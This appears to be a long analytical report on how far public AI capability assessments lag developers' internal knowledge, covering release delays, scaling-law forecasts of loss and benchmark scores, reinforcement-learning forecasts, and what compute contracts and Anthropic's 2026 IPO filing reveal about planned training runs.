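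Many people in the field expect longer waits for models capable of AI research, which matter most to forecasters. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep these models internal, while only 20% expected public deployment. One thought that companies would keep a large base model private and use it to train cheaper models for customers, partly because others could easily copy its abilities if it were released. Some also saw pressures toward release, including the need to earn money from new capabilities and a culture of boasting about them.

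By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, attributes this to an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources. Part of the debate inside the companies was about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The companies may yet decide otherwise, but these expectations and worries, together with the November pause, make a longer wait for models more likely than a shorter one.

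### The assessors' own delay

Outside groups sometimes test a model before its release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several of them, including government organisations, and used their findings in its own risk assessment. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Quartz. Such testers can know about a model before the public does, but whether they help other assessors depends on what they may publish and when.

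METR's work on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, gives a rough idea of how long a published outside check takes. SOFX, a news site, covered Anthropic's report on the model's potential for sabotage, dated February 11, 2026. METR published its review of the report on March 12, 29 days later. New tests could take more or less time than this review of a company document.

Some evidence is hard for outsiders to check, however much time they have. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they gave the company little information. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether the model could automate research. Outside assessors can't repeat that survey, although they can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out.

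The longest part of the delay usually falls between a result's publication and its appearance in a public assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions from many academic fields, as about 26% in August 2025. The Report appeared in February 2026, when that figure was already six months old. If the developer had known its score six weeks before the public did, as happened with Mythos Preview, the total delay would have been seven and a half months, with four-fifths of it coming after the score was public.

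The Report's cut-off was December 2025, so roughly two of the six months went on finishing and publishing the text. Using a more recent score could have cut the delay by up to four months. The figure also keeps ageing until a new edition replaces it. If editions come out once a year and each starts with a six-month-old figure, that figure will be 18 months old when the next edition appears, and its average age over the year will be 12 months.

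Keeping a model secret for as long as GPT-4 was would add seven months to those 12, and the assessment would still account for most of the delay. For an annual report, more frequent updates could therefore help more than earlier announcements by developers. But when an organisation tests a model within weeks of its release, a wait of 15 weeks before the release could easily be the largest part of the delay.

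Developers' own assessments also lag a little. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report was published 30 days after its cut-off, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

### What the months are worth in index points

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly 1.2 points a month:

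points behind = months behind × 14 / 12

At this rate, three months corresponds to 3.5 points, the six weeks for Mythos Preview to 1.6 points, and the six months that had passed since the August 2025 exam score to 7 points. The rate should not be applied to GPT-4, which predates the period that Epoch measured.

The conversion gives an average, but capabilities improve in jumps. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, and releases it three months later. Its staff are 7 points ahead of the public for three months, then level for three months. The average gap is 3.5 points, which matches the formula, but an assessor is always either up to date or one full model behind.

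Brinton measured the gap at Anthropic more directly in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, a November 2026 post on LessWrong. He used a METR chart that dates each internal model by when most employees could use it, and compared the best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average, or 5.4 when he allowed for the time when Fable was unavailable.

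At 14 points a year, 5 points represent 4.3 months of progress. But scores may not rise at quite the same rate on Anthropic's scale as on Epoch's. Mowshowitz takes 1.5 points on Anthropic's scale to be about a month of progress, which would make 5 points equal to 3.3 months. Both figures exceed Shlegeris's 2.5 months, although he was estimating the value of much more than capability scores.

Brinton's average probably overstates how far behind a well-informed assessor was. It compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's public ones, while an assessor could also look at the best releases from OpenAI and Google. The period also starts with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as a larger jump than most of its previous releases. Without that jump, the average might have been much lower.

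But a general index can understate a lead in the particular skill a forecaster cares about. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, and Mowshowitz suspects that this is too low, perhaps because the company didn't train the model in a broad range of general skills. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Some of the difference may be noise, since the later Mythos model did worse. But if the gain is real, Model 2 was further ahead than the index suggests in research work, the skill that could change the pace of progress.

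Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When tests miss improvements, the gap in points can shrink even as the real gap in capabilities grows.

### Records that would settle the matter

Developers could replace most of these estimates with a short list of dates for each frontier model:

- when pretraining ended
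- when the model, or an unfinished version of it, first took a fixed set of benchmarks, and what it scored
- when the first employees could use it, and when most of them could
- when outside testers got access
- when the company announced the model, and when it released it or decided not to
- which internal model each public product came from

The last item would resolve cases like Mythos Preview and Fable 5, where the public received a model related to the internal one. The list would have to include models that the company never released, because omitting them would remove the longest waits from the average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "unreleased models" for those available exclusively or almost exclusively to the developer, because a company may also use a public model for sensitive internal work. Only unreleased models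 give the developer earlier knowledge of what AI can do.

Most of these dates would be of little use to competitors after six months, so a company could publish them late and still let others measure the trend. If competition keeps the lead short, as Shlegeris believes, the time from first score to public result should stay at a couple of months or less for nearly every model. Kokotajlo's argument implies that this delay will lengthen, especially for the models that are best at AI research.

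Some proposed rules would require companies to keep part of this record anyway. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) suggests that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Enforcing this would require someone outside the company to know when each model became public and when staff began using it to develop the next one.

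## How well developers can predict what a planned training run will produce

Before a planned training run starts, a developer has no private test scores for the model, only forecasts, so how much it knows depends on how accurate those forecasts are. Developers can forecast the model's error in predicting text to within a fraction of a percent, but they are much less sure what the model will be able to do, especially when its abilities come from reinforcement learning.

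### From small runs to a forecast

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its error, or loss, is low if it gave the actual next token a high probability. A loss of *L* means that it typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−*L*), so a loss of 2 corresponds to about 14%.

To forecast the loss of a large model, researchers work through these steps:

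1. They settle on a recipe, which covers the model's design, its training data and rules for adjusting settings as the model grows.
2. They use it to train a "ladder" of models of increasing size, all far cheaper than the planned run.
3. They measure each model's loss on text it hasn't seen.
4. They fit a formula to the results.
5. They put the size of the planned run into the formula, and later check the forecast against the real run.

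Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so the ladder requires many training runs at each size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different numbers of combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no regular pattern, with 64 they could extrapolate only weakly, and with 256 they got an accurate scaling law. Their smallest models had 4 million parameters and trained in under an hour on a single chip, which means many university groups could afford the same search.

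The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, and people often call their result the Chinchilla law, after the large model they built to test it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
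- *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- *A* and *a* are constants that set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast this part shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of training text.

The run uses roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

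The constants in the original paper turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off one of its graphs and fitted the formula again. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658

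*L* = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The same calculation works for a small test model and for a run with 100 times Chinchilla's computing power:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.3572 | 0.3557 | 2.5301 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
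| 100 times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The total loss falls by only 4.4% from Chinchilla to the largest run, so a 1% forecast error is larger than it sounds. At the largest run's size, the formula implies that lowering the loss by another 1% would take six times as much computing power, and lowering it by 0.3% would take 1.6 times as much. If the computing power of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumes, a 1% error is equivalent to about 13 months of growth, and a 0.3% error to about three and a half months.

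### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI described an early test of such forecasts in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI researchers predicted its final loss on internal company code that they had kept out of the training data. They used a formula that depends only on computing power, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the forecast was very accurate, but it published a graph rather than a percentage error.

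The researchers also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They set aside the 15 hardest problems in a benchmark called HumanEval and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Before training ended, they recorded a forecast for each group of how often GPT-4 would produce a working program. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

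This method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. It is therefore little help in predicting abilities that small models lack completely, which are often the ones assessors would most like to know about early. The company also published no forecast for the exams that drew so much attention to GPT-4. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of human test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

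OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that was hard to predict. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. For instance, the person might have won a bet that was clearly bad. A graph in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP of training. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending the line would have wrongly predicted that it would do badly.

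OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped others in the field would do the same.

### How accurate forecasts of loss have become

More recent forecasts come with error figures. Marin, a community project that publishes its models, registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used about 1/300 of the computing power of the training run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

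A test on a much larger commercial model gave a similar result. *Universal scaling law* (2026) used Microsoft's published data on MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and on the smaller models in its ladder. It extrapolated across an increase of about 130-fold in computing power, and its estimate was within 0.3% of the final loss. This was easier than a true forecast, because the researchers already had the outcome and used three early measurements from the large run itself.

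Successful forecasts are probably also more likely to be made public than failed ones. *Chinchilla Scaling* shows how an error in a formula can go unnoticed. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the team's paper then rounded the constants. With the rounded constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, while the corrected version gives 1.97. For a run with 100 times the computing power, the figures are 1.81 and 1.89, so the gap widens. Outsiders took two years to publish the correction.

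Even careful fitting may leave a wide range of predictions for a larger run. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied four published ladders of training runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3. For each ladder, they searched for formulas that matched the small runs at least as well as the standard method's formula, then extended them to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the ladder, the most pessimistic formula's estimate of the computing power needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times the most optimistic formula's estimate. These are the extremes of what the data allow, so a typical error would be smaller. Developers can also rule out many of the formulas by first training one or two medium-sized models.

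A forecast's accuracy also depends on how skilfully it is fitted to the smaller runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs, all made from the same smaller ones. A plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149 on average, Marin's own forecast by 0.018, and a machine-learning method that the researchers tried afterwards by 0.009. With hindsight, outsiders could forecast the results better than Marin had because it had published its small runs, which commercial developers rarely do.

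### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, so each token affects it only slightly. A benchmark usually scores only whether the final answer is right, so a small change in the model can change the score a lot or not at all.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, traces where predictability is lost. They tested five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked, for every question, how closely the results followed the computing power used in training.

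On ARC Challenge, the paper's main example benchmark, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, closely followed computing power for about 90% of questions (a correlation above 0.75). The share fell to 40% when only the probability given to the listed answers counted, as in multiple-choice tests. It fell further when answers were scored simply as right or wrong.

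Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if the other 60% is split evenly among the wrong answers, but incorrectly if one of them gets all 60%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong answer, which can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully cancel the forecasting errors.

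*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly on only 18 (39%) as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and the two studies found different patterns on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly in one study and went up and down in the other, although both had trained models on the same text.

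These studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues expect better techniques to make some tasks predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network trained to forecast scores on 66 tasks had an average error of 2.04%, compared with 3.29% for standard formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow a clearer trend than single benchmarks. A developer may therefore be able to forecast its next model's place on a capability index quite well without knowing which abilities will account for the gain.

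Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design, according to research that *Small-Scale Experiments* builds on. This also helps developers predict what a new model will be able to do, as long as they don't change the training data, but it doesn't help them predict an ability that no earlier model had.

Forecasters often predict first how a model's loss on the text of correct solutions will fall with more computing power, then what score a model with that loss will get. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests this method on school mathematics problems. The link from loss to score fitted well, but the loss forecast became inaccurate when extended from small models to several larger ones, which made the predicted scores wrong too. Researchers can sometimes learn the link between loss and score from larger public models,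 but a developer training the largest model in the world has no larger model to learn from.

### Reinforcement learning allows only short forecasts

These methods all predict the results of pretraining, but a growing share of the gains since early 2025 has come from later stages of training. The evidence supports much shorter extrapolations for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

In the most detailed public study, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off:

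*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*k*)

Here *R* is the success rate after reinforcement learning with computing power *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start, and *R*max is the ceiling the rate approaches. At *C*mid the model has made half its possible gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

This curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run on mathematics problems, closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours. For a larger model, the extrapolation went from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These extrapolations covered factors of two and nearly three, whereas forecasts of pretraining loss have covered factors of 130 to 10,000.

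The ceiling also depends on the recipe. When the team used more precise arithmetic in one part of the model, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, and nobody could have predicted this increase from the old curve. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer that compares recipes too early may pick the wrong one and expect too much of it.

Later work found similar limits. Forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) were reliable for mathematics up to twice the computing power, but varied more for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every kind of task. Forecasting is difficult partly because the model learns from its own attempts, so its training material changes as it improves.

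Developers often plan much larger steps than these. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Companies may have better private forecasting methods, but the public evidence suggests that the result of a step that large is only partly predictable.

### When developers' expectations were wrong

Developers have expected both too much and too little of their own models. OpenAI, for example, expected too little of ChatGPT. Its staff had the model and could test it as much as they liked, but they did not foresee how the public would react to it, which no scaling law predicts.

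The main example of developers expecting too much is the large training runs that were reported as disappointing in late 2024. Willison (2024) quotes a Bloomberg article saying that Anthropic had removed a mention of its planned Opus 3.5 from its website. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still intended to release the model but repeatedly declined to say when. He called "scaling laws" a misnomer because they were only "empirical regularities". He was betting that they would continue, but wasn't certain.

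The reports don't show whether the forecasts of loss were wrong. A run can disappoint because its loss is higher than predicted, or because the model is less useful than people had hoped even though its loss matches the prediction. GPT-4.5 seems to be an example of the second. It improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI later discontinued it. If most of the other disappointing runs were similar, the companies' formulas predicted loss well, and the mistake was to expect a given fall in loss to make models more useful by as much as it had before.

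Two cases from 2026 suggest, though less clearly, that developers can also be surprised by what a training run produces. Anthropic added the 24-hour review in response to early signs from Claude Mythos Preview, but could have scheduled it before training began if it had been confident how capable the model would be. OpenAI must have expected a less useful model, or a later one, when it made the plans that it then brought forward by six months because of GPT-6 Astra. Neither company has published its predictions, so outsiders can't tell how large the surprises were.

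Developers can also be wrong about each other, as with the surprise over DeepSeek v3. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its early work on teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning. If that is true, its staff didn't realise how valuable their secret was.

### What an internal forecast is worth to an assessor

An outsider can work out from published laws roughly how fast loss falls as training compute grows. Microsoft's law for its MAI models is *L* = 0.696 + 0.428 × (*C*/10^22)^(−0.177), where *C* is the FLOP used in training. Under this law, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above the minimum of 0.70. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives almost the same rate when model size and training text grow together, but its minimum is 1.82. Companies measure loss on different texts and in different ways, so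 an outsider can't use one company's formula to predict the loss of another's model.

Even an outsider who had a developer's formula would have to guess the size of the run. If the guess were three times too high or too low, the forecast loss for the largest run in the table above would be off by up to 0.8%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in the published forecasts. Measured in months of growth in computing power, the outsider's error would be up to eight months and the developer's about two to three and a half. An outsider could reduce the developer's advantage by finding out how large the run is.

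For abilities, the developer's advantage is harder to measure and probably smaller in relation to the total uncertainty:

| Forecast made before the run | Developer | Outsider with public results |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Within 0.2% to 0.3% in the best published cases | Knows roughly how fast loss falls, but not its level |
| Average of many benchmarks | Fairly good if the data and methods stay similar | Fairly good if the pace of progress stays the same |
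| One particular benchmark | Often unreliable | Often unreliable, without small runs to check |
| Gains from reinforcement learning | Reliable for about twice the computing power already tested | Depends on past releases |
| Usefulness and public reaction | Has been badly wrong | Has been badly wrong |

Outsiders can predict quite a lot without private data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models without training any of their own. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 past models. They then used a method that needs only a model's release date to predict how it would rank against other models, and used that ranking to predict its scores as an agent. They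 predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with a simple setup would succeed on 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the best agents on 87%.

The 33-point gap between those two figures comes largely from how people build an agent around a model, which a forecast of loss would not capture. The team also warned that its predictions might be too low, because the method didn't account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer. OpenAI's staff had known about this change in the pace of progress months before the public did.

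A developer's small runs are most useful to an assessor for detecting improvements in the training recipe. If a new recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with half the computing power, the small runs will show it before the large run begins. An outsider has to wait for the finished model, and may then attribute the improvement to chance or to a larger run.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla law before DeepMind published it, which matters because the law changed the accepted advice on how to use more computing power. The earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase mainly for a larger model, making it 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens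 with the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over seven points higher than Gopher.

The corrected formula gives a sense of how large a lead this secret provided. It puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, which a model trained according to the new advice could have reached with about half the computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so an outsider who knew exactly how much a company had but still assumed the old recipe would have been about five months behind.

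The example shows that insiders can forecast better than outsiders, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean otherwise. But one secret recipe can explain only a temporary lag in outside assessments, because it moves the forecast forward once and insiders lose their advantage when someone publishes the recipe or a competitor finds it. Outside assessments would keep falling behind only if companies kept making such discoveries faster than outsiders learned of them. That could happen if AI speeds up the research, since a company could then test many more recipes on small models before anyone outside saw the results.

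An assessor who could ask a developer for only one thing should ask for a comparison of the new training recipe with the previous one at several model sizes, ideally with each model's benchmark scores and the forecast the company drew from them. The comparison would show whether the pace of improvement was changing, and the assessor could later check the forecast against the finished model. The predicted loss of the next model would be far less informative, because it means little to anyone without the company's own test data.

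## What compute build-outs and investor filings reveal about planned training runs

Outsiders have a better chance of working out the size of a planned training run than anything else a developer privately knows. A company can keep its methods and test scores secret, but it can't hide a data center that draws as much electricity as a large city, or a contract that its supplier has to report to shareholders. An assessor can use this evidence to estimate, often more than a year ahead, how much computing power a company will have. The share that the company will put into one run is much harder to estimate, so estimates of a run's size are uncertain by about a factor of ten.

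### Contracts, permits and pictures from above

| Signal | What outsiders learn | How far ahead | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market filings | Money a company has promised to spend, by period | One year closely, later years in outline | The division between training runs and everything else |
| Capital spending plans | Total investment in chips and buildings | About a year | Whose models the chips will train |
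| Supplier contracts | Who buys from whom, sometimes with a price and an end date | One to several years | Deals that a supplier reports only within a larger total |
| Power permits | How much electricity a site may use or generate | Months to a few years | The tenant, in some cases, and how much power it will really use |
| Satellite images | Progress of construction, and cooling equipment | Months to about two years | Which chips are inside and what they compute |

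Capital spending is the easiest of these to look up but the hardest to connect with a model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. If one of them raises its spending, the extra chips might train its own next model, train Anthropic's, or just serve customers.

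Supplier contracts can be more specific. In September 2025 the chip designer Broadcom told investors about a $10 billion order from a customer it didn't name. In December it named Anthropic as the customer and said the company had ordered another $11 billion of equipment for delivery in late 2026. Anyone following Broadcom's results therefore knew about that hardware about a year before it was due. Anthropic's two largest deals, with Amazon and Google, each appear in the supplier's filings only as part of a much larger figure, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Press reports put the Amazon deal at close to $100 billion and the Google deal at over a gigawatt, with as many as one million Google-designed chips.

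Permits and images are most useful together. In early 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 turbines at the site. An assessor who had read only the application would have underestimated how much generating capacity the site already had.

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment it can see. It estimates that sites have taken between about one and four years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. The start of construction therefore gives at least about a year's warning that a company will have more computing power, though the company may not start a bigger training run as soon as the power comes on.

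### Anthropic's commitments, in total and by year

Anthropic gave outsiders a much closer look at its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft in June and published the filing on 26 October. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

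People who read the filing reached very different totals for computing. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, with $417 billion in deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave at least $475 billion for cloud services, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more. The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), wrote of nearly a trillion dollars. Some of the differences come from what each writer included, such as leases for the data centres that Anthropic is starting to set up for itself. The figure also grew, and an amendment of 10 November gave $900.9 billion in purchase and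 lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The timetable matters more to a forecaster than the total. Half of the $900.9 billion falls between 2031 and 2045, too late to matter much for any model Anthropic is planning now. But $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026. Anthropic's computing expenses in the second quarter of 2026 were $5.6 billion, or $22.4 billion at an annual rate, so the coming year's obligations are more than three times the recent rate of spending. This comparison is rough because some of the money pays for equipment that will last several years. Even so, outsiders could see from the filing, up to a year ahead, that Anthropic's computing power would probably grow very fast.

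Anthropic's expected costs appear to grow more slowly in the later years. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs before the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. That is only two-thirds more than in the first year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumed that the computing power of the largest training runs could grow fivefold every year. These figures don't establish that Anthropic expects a slowdown, since it will sign more contracts before then and each dollar will buy more computing power.

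Amodei has also said that Anthropic commits to less capacity than it expects to need. EconoTimes reports that he told a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects demand to be higher about nine times in ten. Anyone who reads the commitments as Anthropic's best forecast will therefore guess too low. This is an unusual case in which a public number understates what insiders believe for commercial reasons rather than secrecy.

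Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs, and could use this to compete with it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft presumably see at least part of what Anthropic uses, and when, so they know a good deal more than the public does. Protecting competitive secrets from these three rivals is therefore a weaker reason for withholding the same figures from assessors.

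### What Anthropic told investors about its next models

Mowshowitz reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". He says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, highlights two additions to the risk section. First, Anthropic said that it had in the past failed to promptly notice large increases in the speed of its research, and that this could happen again. Second, it said it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It based this on internal estimates and on what it expected from its next generation of models. It had concluded that no existing model had crossed the threshold, though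 it was still evaluating the underlying data.

The second addition is a private forecast about the pace of progress, based partly on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic gave no number and no date more precise than "soon", so an assessor could tell which way to revise a forecast but not by how much. IT之家 mentions the sceptical reading that a company selling shares benefits from seeming close to a breakthrough, which may be part of the explanation. But the first addition is unflattering to Anthropic, which in effect admits there that management did not know how fast its own laboratory was moving. That admission also supports the sceptics' view that insiders can miss a change of pace around them.

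Anthropic's IPO filing gave outsiders almost no information about planned training runs. The company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, but according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), it did not identify the model, say when the delay took place or explain whether it would affect the launch. None of these accounts of the filing mentions the size of a coming run, its method or the scores the company expects from it.

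### SpaceX's prospectus and OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

Some of Anthropic's plans first became public through SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, rents out computing power, and went public in June 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. That is $45 billion over three years. At that rate, 100 days of capacity would cost $4.1 billion, well within the $1 billion to $10 billion that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected for the next generation of training runs. The contract could therefore supply enough computing power for such a run, although nothing in it obliges Anthropic to use the chips for training.

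Forlini reports that Anthropic and SpaceX signed a series of deals between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. The figure in the June prospectus was less than half that, so an assessor who relied on it would have been out of date within five months. The original agreement also allowed cancellation, so the total could have fallen instead.

OpenAI has not yet published a filing of this kind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in autumn 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for roughly 30 gigawatts. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. If that total covers the five years from 2026, it averages $120 billion a year, compared with $175 billion a year for the commitments Altman described.

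| Company | Figure | Period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion before 2031 | To 2045 | Amended S-1 |
| SpaceX, as Anthropic's supplier | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Prospectus |
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Chief executive's statements |
| OpenAI | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Press report of what it told investors |

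The two OpenAI figures may both be accurate, because they cover different periods and may count different things, but outsiders have no payment schedule they could use to reconcile them. They may get one soon, since Parekh writes that people now expect OpenAI to go public in 2027.

### How securities law shapes what companies say

Because of American securities law, outsiders can learn Anthropic's spending for the next year to the nearest hundred million dollars, but nothing about the model that money will pay for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to describe their large cash commitments and any known trends likely to affect their results. They don't have to list planned training runs unless leaving one out would make something else they said misleading. Companies may also black out commercially sensitive details in the contracts they file if investors don't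 need those details.

Precise forecasts carry a legal risk. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, buyers of the shares can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies that come with meaningful warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be vague in October 2026 than it will have in its later reports to shareholders.

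Anthropic also had to be careful about what it said outside the filing. When it announced the confidential draft in June, it cited Rule 135, which allows a company to give brief notice of a planned offering. It said in the notice that it had not yet set the price or number of shares and was not offering anything for sale. A long essay about the next model's capabilities could have looked like an attempt to attract buyers.

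Risk warnings in investor filings are legally useful and easy to include. Anthropic's filing devotes 90 pages to them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), including warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An assessor can't infer much from a general warning, since a cautious lawyer would include it whether or not the company had new evidence.

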